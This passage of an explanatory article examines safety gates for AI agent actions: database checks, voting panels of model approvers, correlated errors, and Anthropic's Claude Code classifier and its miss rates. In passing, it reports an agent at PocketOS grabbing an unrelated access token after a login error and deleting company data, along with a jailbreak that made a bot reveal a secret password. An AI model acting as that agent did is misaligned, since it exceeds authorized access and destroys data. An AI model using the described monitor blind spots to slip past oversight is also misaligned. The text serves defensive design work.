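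The same problem limits what a rule can do about the $250,000 invoice. The 30-day rule can flag the account as new, but it can't verify that the supplier really changed banks. It is useful because it ensures that someone or something else checks, however convincing the invoice is.

### Checking the database during the change

Suppose every approver votes for a payment at 10:00, the accounts department puts the supplier on hold at 10:01, and the gate releases the payment at 10:02. The payment is wrong even though every vote was right at the time. Different models or better evidence wouldn't prevent this if the models read the evidence before the hold.

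Besides comparing models and evidence sources in simulation, Zheng and colleagues tested this problem on a working database. A gate had to allow or block changes such as altering the database's structure, switching to a different saved copy or restarting a failed job. They ran each of eight policies on 216 episodes, which covered twelve tasks under six conditions.

In one condition, covering 36 episodes, a separate program changed the data between the gate's last check and the action. Some changes were harmless, but others made the action unsafe, for example by withdrawing an approval. Two policies relied only on votes by a pair of language models. In the first, both models read the same stored copy of the data, and in the second, one of them read the database directly. Both policies let through the same twelve unsafe actions. These were the only unsafe actions the second policy let through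 in all 216 episodes, so its better evidence had prevented every other kind of failure in the test.

A database can close this gap with a transaction, a group of operations that take effect together or not at all. The gate locks the database against other writers, checks the conditions, makes the change and releases the lock, so nobody can withdraw an approval between the check and the change. Zheng and colleagues tried a full check, which covered every condition for a safe action, and a partial check, which covered the state of the data and duplicate actions but not approvals.

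| Check | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Two models, same stored copy | 9.3% | 48.6% |
| Two models, one reading the database directly | 5.6% | 40.7% |
| Partial check just before the transaction | 16.2% | 80.6% |
| Partial check inside the transaction | 13.0% | 81.0% |
| Two models, one reading the database directly, plus partial check inside the transaction | 2.8% | 41.2% |
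| Full check inside the transaction | 0% | 81.0% |

The full check let through no unsafe actions in 216 episodes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.4 percent. It also completed far more tasks safely than either two-model vote. The gap is partly due to one of the small models, Phi-4-mini, which rejected nearly every change to the database's structure, so better models would probably narrow it. The database checks took milliseconds, while the votes typically took about six seconds on Zheng and colleagues' laptop-sized machine.

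Moving the partial check inside the transaction reduced unsafe actions from 16 to 9 in the 36 episodes with late changes, but the difference was not statistically significant. All nine involved approvals or extra conditions that the partial check did not cover.

The zero for the full check partly reflects how Zheng and colleagues defined an unsafe action. They counted an action as unsafe if it violated the task's written conditions when it took effect, and the full check tested the same conditions at the same moment. The result shows that the mechanism works, but not whether the conditions describe everything that could go wrong. In He and Yu's example, a condition named "active-restores-exist" only counted storage volumes, so a database could check it inside a transaction and still delete the company's last usable backup.

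The 36 episodes also don't show how often data changes between the check and the action, because the experimenters forced the change to happen then. In a smaller test with random delays of up to 50 milliseconds, the change fell in that gap in four of 20 episodes for each policy, and three of those actions were unsafe. If a payment waits overnight for a human signature, the data has much more time to change.

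### When such a check cannot be written

The gate can run a full check only if the database holds everything needed to decide whether the action is safe. In the simulated part of Zheng and colleagues' study, 9 of the 48 tasks had no database check, and the checks for the other tasks left out conditions about company policy and data integrity.

For the $250,000 invoice, a database check can confirm that the account number hasn't changed since the approvers saw it, that the supplier isn't on hold and that the invoice is unpaid. The database doesn't record whether the account belongs to the supplier, so the approvers still have to judge that.

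The action may also take place in another organization's system. The manufacturer can lock its own supplier list while it sends a payment order, but it can't lock the bank's records. Zheng and colleagues tested only one local database with one other program writing to it, so their results don't cover this situation.

A payment sent over a network can also be made twice by mistake. If the bank makes the payment but its reply gets lost, the manufacturer's software may try again. The usual protection is to give each request an identifier and have the receiving system return its earlier answer when the same identifier arrives again. In the live test, this prevented duplicates in all 96 retried requests. Without identifiers, some retries repeated a switch between saved copies. More approvers wouldn't solve this, because the payment they approved was correct the first time.

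When the database can check only some of the conditions, an operator can add review by a model and a person. In the simulated tasks, Zheng and colleagues ran the database check first and, if the action passed, had one model review it using a separate source. The gate referred the action to a person when no database check was available. Unsafe actions fell to 0.8 percent of all tasks, compared with 6.7 percent for the database check and referrals alone. But the gate sent 56.2 percent of the tasks to a person, and the researchers assumed that this person never approved anything unsafe.

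### What the classifier in Claude Code reads

Anthropic has tested both people and a model as approvers in Claude Code, which provides some evidence about how people perform in that role. The software asks the user to approve most commands in manual mode, and asks a second language model, called the classifier, in auto mode.

The classifier reviews only some actions. According to Anthropic's documentation, the software first applies the user's fixed rules, which can allow an action, block it or require the user's approval. It then approves most actions that only read data or edit files in the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. When it enters auto mode, it suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary programs to run, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.

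A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block actions that violate it. But the classifier reads the limit from the conversation each time, so the limit can be lost if the software removes that message to shorten a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for any limit that needs a firm guarantee.

Anthropic's classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving a bad action, and hides the results of searches and commands because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. The classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user had authorized when Anthropic included the explanations and results. When it saw only the agent's commands, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked some that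 the user had plainly requested.

Without the results, the classifier can't determine whether an agent trying to cancel job "abc123" looked up that ID or made it up. According to the documentation, the current version also reads the project's CLAUDE.md file and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a report on whether any such work exists.

Anthropic's examples of behavior to block include an agent searching for other access tokens after a login error. The agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file after a similar error, so a classifier with this rule might have stopped it before it deleted the company's data.

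### Why the second stage misses more

The software blocks an action only if both stages of the classifier flag it, so approval from either stage is enough. This makes it a 1-of-2 rule rather than a requirement that both stages approve.

The quick stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is told to block when in doubt. The slower stage, which reasons before deciding, can't catch dangerous actions that the quick stage missed, and it creates a new miss whenever it wrongly clears one that the quick stage blocked. This is why adding it raised the miss rate on the 52 real actions described earlier from 6.6 to 17 percent.

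Anthropic also tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company. The quick stage missed 18 attempts and the slower stage cleared another 39, so the classifier missed 5.7 percent in total.

For a coding agent that runs hundreds of small commands, fewer interruptions may be worth some extra misses. For a rare and expensive action, an operator could require both stages to approve. On the same 52 actions, the miss rate would then be at most the quick stage's 6.6 percent, but the gate would block at least 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. The additional protection might be small, because both stages run on the same model and read the same prompt except for the final instruction.

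### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the researchers were measuring. Once per session, the software replaced a normal permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command had no effect.

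The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

As a second check, the testers would have added few refusals to the classifier's, even though people's mistakes might be expected to differ from a model's. The testers refused only 6 commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved.

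| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers and the classifier had failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both. In fact 110 did, which corresponds to a φ of only about 0.09. Requiring approval from both would still have reduced the classifier's misses only from 116 to 110, because the testers approved almost everything. Yang's measure gives this pair 1.92 layers, where 2 means full independence, but two checks with such unequal accuracy can't score below 1.88. An approver's independence adds little protection unless the approver also catches a reasonable share of dangerous actions.

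These figures come from Anthropic, which built the classifier, commissioned the experiment and used the results to justify making auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't say how often the testers or the classifier rejected safe commands in the experiment. The testers also had less reason to be careful than someone working on their own company's systems, since nothing they valued was at risk. The classifier probably had an easier task than usual because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. An earlier version of the classifier caught 83 percent of the 52 real actions, where it was often hard to tell what the user had consented to.

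Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model classified 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of auto mode sessions. This difference is consistent with the experiment, but users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and people who approve commands manually may use Claude Code for different work.

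How often the software asks, and what it asks about, may affect how carefully people review. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's requests to run individual actions, but they reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes before starting work. They may reject many plans because they want a different design rather than because they see a danger. Still, the rejection rate suggests that people don't approve plans automatically.

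Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice may be consistent with the experiment, which tested people clicking through mostly routine requests. The manufacturer could use its 30-day rule to send an employee only the few payments with new bank details, and require the employee to call the supplier before approving each one. The employee would then have time to investigate, and the call would provide evidence that the language models lack. Anthropic's experiment didn't test anyone under those conditions, so its 13.6 percent is a poor estimate of how many frauds that employee would catch.

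## How many approvals to require, and how to test the panel

When the manufacturer's gate blocks a genuine invoice, an employee has to call the supplier before the payment goes out. Suppose the call and the delay cost 25 dollars on average. When the gate approves a fraudulent invoice, the manufacturer loses the full amount. The number of approvals the manufacturer should require depends on these two costs and on how common fraud is.

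### Weighing the two errors

The expected loss, which Li and Hai use to score panels, takes all three into account:

loss = share of safe actions blocked + κ × share of unsafe actions approved

κ = (share of proposals that are unsafe × cost of a false approval) / (share that are safe × cost of a false rejection)

A gate that blocks everything has a loss of exactly 1, which is a useful benchmark.

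Suppose 1 percent of invoices are fraudulent. For a 2,500-dollar invoice, a false approval costs 100 times as much as a false rejection, so κ is 0.01 × 100 / 0.99, or about 1. For a 250,000-dollar invoice, the ratio is 10,000 and κ is about 101. The table shows the loss for the approvers used earlier, who each wrongly approve 5 percent of fraudulent invoices and wrongly reject 10 percent of genuine ones. In the last column, they share a single answer 30 percent of the time.

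| Rule | $2,500 invoice, independent | $250,000 invoice, independent | $250,000 invoice, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 0.15 | 5.15 | 5.15 |
| 1-of-3 | 0.15 | 14.41 | 11.63 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 2.08 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1.74 |

Two approvals are best for the small invoice and three for the large one. The manufacturer doesn't need to know its costs exactly, because each rule is best over a wide range of costs. With these approvers, one approval is best for invoices below about 500 dollars, two for those up to about 84,000 dollars, and three above that. The share of fraudulent invoices matters as much as the costs. If only one invoice in a thousand were fraudulent, κ for the 250,000-dollar invoice would be about 10, and two approvals would be best.

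The common cause raises the loss under unanimity about sixfold, from 0.28 to 1.74, but unanimity is still the best of the three voting rules. When the approvers share an answer, they all vote the same way, so every threshold gives the same result. The threshold matters only in the other 70 percent of cases, where they vote independently. The point for switching from two approvals to three therefore stays at 84,000 dollars, as long as the approvers share answers equally often on genuine and fraudulent invoices.

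The panel's loss of 1.74 is worse than the loss of 1 from blocking everything. Its errors cost about 43 dollars per invoice, compared with 7 dollars if the approvers were independent. Calling every supplier would cost about 25 dollars per invoice, assuming the call always exposes a fraud. A manufacturer that wrongly assumed independence would pick the right threshold but would be wrong to rely on the panel at all.

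The best number of approvals to require can change if the approvers share answers only on fraudulent invoices. Requiring unanimity then prevents fewer frauds than it would with independent approvers, but blocks just as many genuine invoices. The invoice size above which three approvals are best rises to about 121,000 dollars, so a manufacturer that assumed independence would require three approvals for a 100,000-dollar invoice instead of two.

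### Choosing thresholds from recorded votes

Li and Hai tested how much it helps to account for costs and correlations when choosing a threshold. They estimated each approver's error rates and the correlations between approvers from the odd-numbered items in their vote data. They then used these estimates to choose a threshold for each panel of three to nine approvers, and measured the panel's loss on the even-numbered items.

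| How they chose the threshold | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Lowest expected loss, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Lowest expected loss, using the measured correlations | 50.77 |

Taking the costs into account produced about four-fifths of the improvement. Also using the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 40.9 percent of cases, but reduced the loss by only another 1.73 points (uncertainty range 0.7 to 2.3). In many of those cases, two thresholds probably had almost the same loss. The threshold could change because the model allows partial correlations, which can differ between pairs of approvers and between good and bad items.

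Using the correlations made more difference to predicting how well a panel would do. Li and Hai's predictions of the loss were typically off by 0.19 when they assumed independence and by 0.09 when they used the correlations. As in the invoice example, assuming independence can lead to a reasonable threshold but a badly wrong estimate of the remaining risk.

These tests only covered κ from 0.25 to 4. If 1 percent of proposals are unsafe, a κ of 4 means that a false approval costs about 400 times as much as a false rejection, so the results don't directly cover a 250,000-dollar payment. The even-numbered and odd-numbered items also came from the same four benchmarks, and an operator's real cases may differ more from its test cases.

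### When a unanimous vote is not enough

A unanimous vote can be weaker evidence that an invoice is genuine than a split vote, even though a k-of-n rule treats every additional approval as a reason to go ahead. In the earlier example, where four approvers share answers only on fraudulent invoices, a 4–0 vote in favor was 44 times as likely on a genuine invoice as on a fraudulent one, while a 3–1 vote was 877 times as likely.

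Paying reduces the expected loss only if this ratio exceeds κ. For the $250,000 invoice, κ is 101, so the manufacturer should pay after a 3–1 vote but not after a 4–0 vote. Requiring a minimum number of approvals can't produce this result, because any minimum that three approvals meet is also met by four.

Li and Hai found that nine approvals from a panel of nine can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good than eight approvals, when each member approves 75 percent of good proposals and 25 percent of bad ones. They tried 162 combinations of settings, and in 38 of them more approvals were sometimes weaker evidence. In all 38, the correlation between members' votes was different for good proposals than for bad ones.

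Programming a gate to pay only when someone objects would still be unwise. The reversal depends on a difference in correlation that is hard to measure, and Li and Hai's averages for models from different families were nearly equal on good and bad items. In Kohli's panel of nine models, unanimous verdicts were right much more often than divided ones. For its largest payments, the manufacturer could instead require evidence from a source the approvers don't share, such as the call to the supplier, even after a unanimous vote.

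### Checking again and again

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) proposes a method whose failure rate is supposed to fall exponentially as an operator spends more on checking. One model writes a response, and n copies of a checker vote on it. The model keeps writing new responses until at least k copies approve one.

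In one of their tests, a customer service bot running on the old GPT-3.5 Turbo model had a password it was supposed to keep secret. One trick got the bot to reveal the password in 11 of 50 responses. Each checker approved about 95 percent of the safe responses and 18 percent of the unsafe ones. From these figures, Watts and Sokol estimated that enough checkers could reduce failures to one in a trillion, at 41 times the cost of an unchecked response.

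That estimate treats all unsafe responses as equally likely to fool a checker. A more careful estimate gives each response its own approval rate, as Eckhardt and Lee gave each input its own difficulty. The cost of reducing the risk to one in a trillion then rises to about 160 times that of an unchecked response.

The exponential fall depends on the checkers voting independently once the response is fixed. That assumption is reasonable for repeated samples from one model, because the software draws each sample separately. But the checkers may still share a weakness, which would appear as a high approval rate for a particular unsafe response. Watts and Sokol's proof therefore also requires the response that the checkers approve most often to be safe. If it is unsafe, stricter voting makes that response more likely to be the one that gets through. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can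 fully guarantee that the most-approved response is safe when the number of possible responses is enormous.

With six checkers and four required approvals, 32 of 1,000 approved responses revealed the password. This rate of 3.2 percent is between the simple estimate of 2.2 percent and the careful estimate of 4.2 percent. Both estimates were therefore reasonable at this level, but a rate of one in a trillion is about ten orders of magnitude lower. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a hint about the password that every checker accepts. A sample of 50 responses would include no such response 95 percent of the time, and adding checkers could not reduce the failure rate below about 1 in 800.

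Writing a new response makes sense when a question has a safe answer, but rewording a fraudulent invoice doesn't make it safe to pay. If the proposer could submit the same invoice to ten independent 2-of-3 votes, the chance of at least one approval would rise from 0.7 to 7 percent. The gate should therefore record each rejection and allow another vote only if there is new evidence.

### Testing a panel on known frauds

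To calculate its expected loss, the manufacturer needs the panel's real error rates, including how often all the approvers are wrong at once. Yang's study of rules and model judges is a useful guide to measuring them.

The manufacturer first collects invoices already known to be fraudulent or genuine. The fraudulent ones could include past frauds, attempts that employees caught and realistic made-up examples. The genuine ones are for measuring false rejections. The manufacturer should keep the difficult cases. For one of Yang's collections, a person relabeled 224 actions without seeing the original labels and disagreed with 31 of them. The final collection excludes those 31, which made the labels more reliable but probably also removed some of the hardest cases.

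Every approver then votes on every invoice in isolation, and the software stores each vote with the model version, the instructions and the evidence source. The version needs checking because the provider may not supply the one requested. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the service used Opus 4.8 for 50 of 112 batches. For 36 of those batches, the only trace of the change was the model name recorded with each call.

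Before counting errors, the manufacturer has to decide whether referring a fraud to a person counts as catching it. In Yang's data, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4 percent of dangerous actions when referrals counted as catches and 9.8 percent when they didn't. Switching between the two counting rules reversed five of the study's conclusions.

The manufacturer can then multiply the approvers' separate miss rates and compare the product with the share of frauds that they all missed. If that share is well above the product, the approvers don't fail independently. The manufacturer should also make this comparison for each pair, since two approvers will miss the same fraud more often than three will, which gives it more joint misses to count.

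Concluding that approvers fail independently is harder to justify. Yang ran two statistical tests of independence. A pair of judges that clearly failed together passed the more lenient one, so Yang didn't accept passing it as evidence of independence for any pair. The manufacturer could try its own test on two copies of the same model. If the test doesn't detect that the copies fail together, it can't be trusted to detect shared failures among other approvers.

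The manufacturer should choose its panel and threshold on half of the cases and measure errors on the other half, as Li and Hai did. If it used the same cases for both, the chosen panel would look good partly by luck.

He and Yu advise estimating the risk again whenever the models, instructions, data sources or type of task change. In Yang's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 of 560 dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 76 of 379 harmless ones, while Sonnet 5 missed 95 and wrongly flagged 4. The judges tended to miss the same actions with either version, but a threshold that suited a panel with Sonnet 4.6 could let through too many dangerous actions with Sonnet 5.

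### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the three approvers never all miss the same fraud in the test. If their true rate of joint misses is r, the chance of seeing none in n unrelated cases is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when n is 3/r. The manufacturer can then say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as a regulatory requirement for new drugs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that seeing no side effects doesn't prove a treatment has none, and adds that it matters how thoroughly the researchers looked.

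| Claim about joint misses | Unsafe cases needed, with no joint miss |
|---|---|
| Below 1 percent | 300 |
| Below 0.1 percent | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 8,000 | 24,000 |

A single joint miss raises the number of cases needed to support the 0.1 percent claim from 3,000 to about 4,700. Even the three independent approvers behind the 1-in-8,000 figure would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 24,000 cases without a joint miss. In practice, a panel's true joint miss rate has to be considerably lower than the claimed rate for the panel to pass the test.

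If 100 of the 10,000 invoices the manufacturer receives each year are fraudulent, it would take 30 years to collect 3,000 real frauds and 240 years to collect 24,000. Invented cases are quicker to produce, but changing the names and amounts on the same few forgeries adds little to the test, because approvers that miss one version will probably miss the others.

A few hundred frauds can show that approvers are strongly correlated, even though thousands may not be enough to confirm that they are independent. Two approvers that each miss 5 percent of frauds would both miss an average of 1.4 out of 560 if their misses were independent, and 9.4 if φ were 0.3. The chance of five or more joint misses would be about 1 percent for the independent pair and 96 percent for the correlated pair.

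The manufacturer also doesn't need to prove the 1-in-8,000 figure to decide whether to use the panel. If a panel that must be unanimous blocks 27.1 percent of genuine 250,000-dollar invoices, using it costs less than calling every supplier as long as it approves fewer than 0.72 percent of fraudulent ones. A test on about 415 frauds would establish that if the panel approves none of them, provided future frauds resemble those in the test, which could stop being true if a fraudster studies the approvers.

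### Delay, cost and blocked work

Voting costs much less than wrongly blocking invoices. He and Yu's largest panels cost 8 cents per action, and at that price voting on 10,000 invoices a year would cost the manufacturer 800 dollars. Requiring unanimity from three independent approvers would block about 2,700 genuine invoices, which would cost about 67,000 dollars at 25 dollars each. It therefore makes sense to require unanimity only for large payments, and to pay for better approvers if they wrongly reject fewer invoices.

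Watts and Sokol suggest asking the approvers one at a time and stopping as soon as the outcome is certain. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a genuine invoice would then need an average of 2.2 votes rather than 3. This saves computation but usually takes longer than voting in parallel. The manufacturer also can't count joint misses on invoices where some approvers never voted.

The approvers in He and Yu's largest panels typically needed about four seconds, so most of the delay will come from people. He and Yu assumed, without measuring it, that a human review typically takes 12 minutes and takes more than 45 minutes one time in twenty. Other actions can also cause delays. If one changes the system before the gate carries out an approved action, the approval expires and the panel has to vote again. He and Yu track changes separately for each part of the system so that unrelated actions don't cancel each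 other's approvals.

### What to do when the approvers disagree

A split vote may mean that the approvers lack an important fact. In one of He and Yu's examples, an agent wants to replace a database password, but the evidence doesn't show whether the programs that use it are ready for the new one. The right response is to reject or escalate the request until someone supplies that information. When the approvers disagree about the supplier's new account, the gate can ask for the supplier's confirmation before another vote.

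Disagreements between a model and a fixed check need a different rule. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes that a mechanical rejection should always override a model's approval. For example, if the payment database shows that the manufacturer has already paid an invoice, three approvals shouldn't release a second payment. But the 30-day rule for new accounts should send an invoice to an employee rather than reject it for good, since suppliers sometimes change banks.

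An approver that crashes or runs out of time should count as not having approved. Otherwise, a technical failure would lower the number of approvals an action needs. But if approval must be unanimous, a single unavailable model would stop every payment. He and Yu recommend an emergency procedure that lets people override the gate in such cases, with strong identity checks, a limit on how often they can use it, and a later review of each use.

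The manufacturer can test how often all three approvers accept a forgery by sending known forgeries through the working gate, with the payment step switched off for those invoices. It would learn less from reviewing split votes, which don't include the frauds that deceived every approver, or from checking paid invoices at random, which would find few of them. In the common-cause example, only about 1 in 5,000 invoices paid under unanimity is fraudulent.
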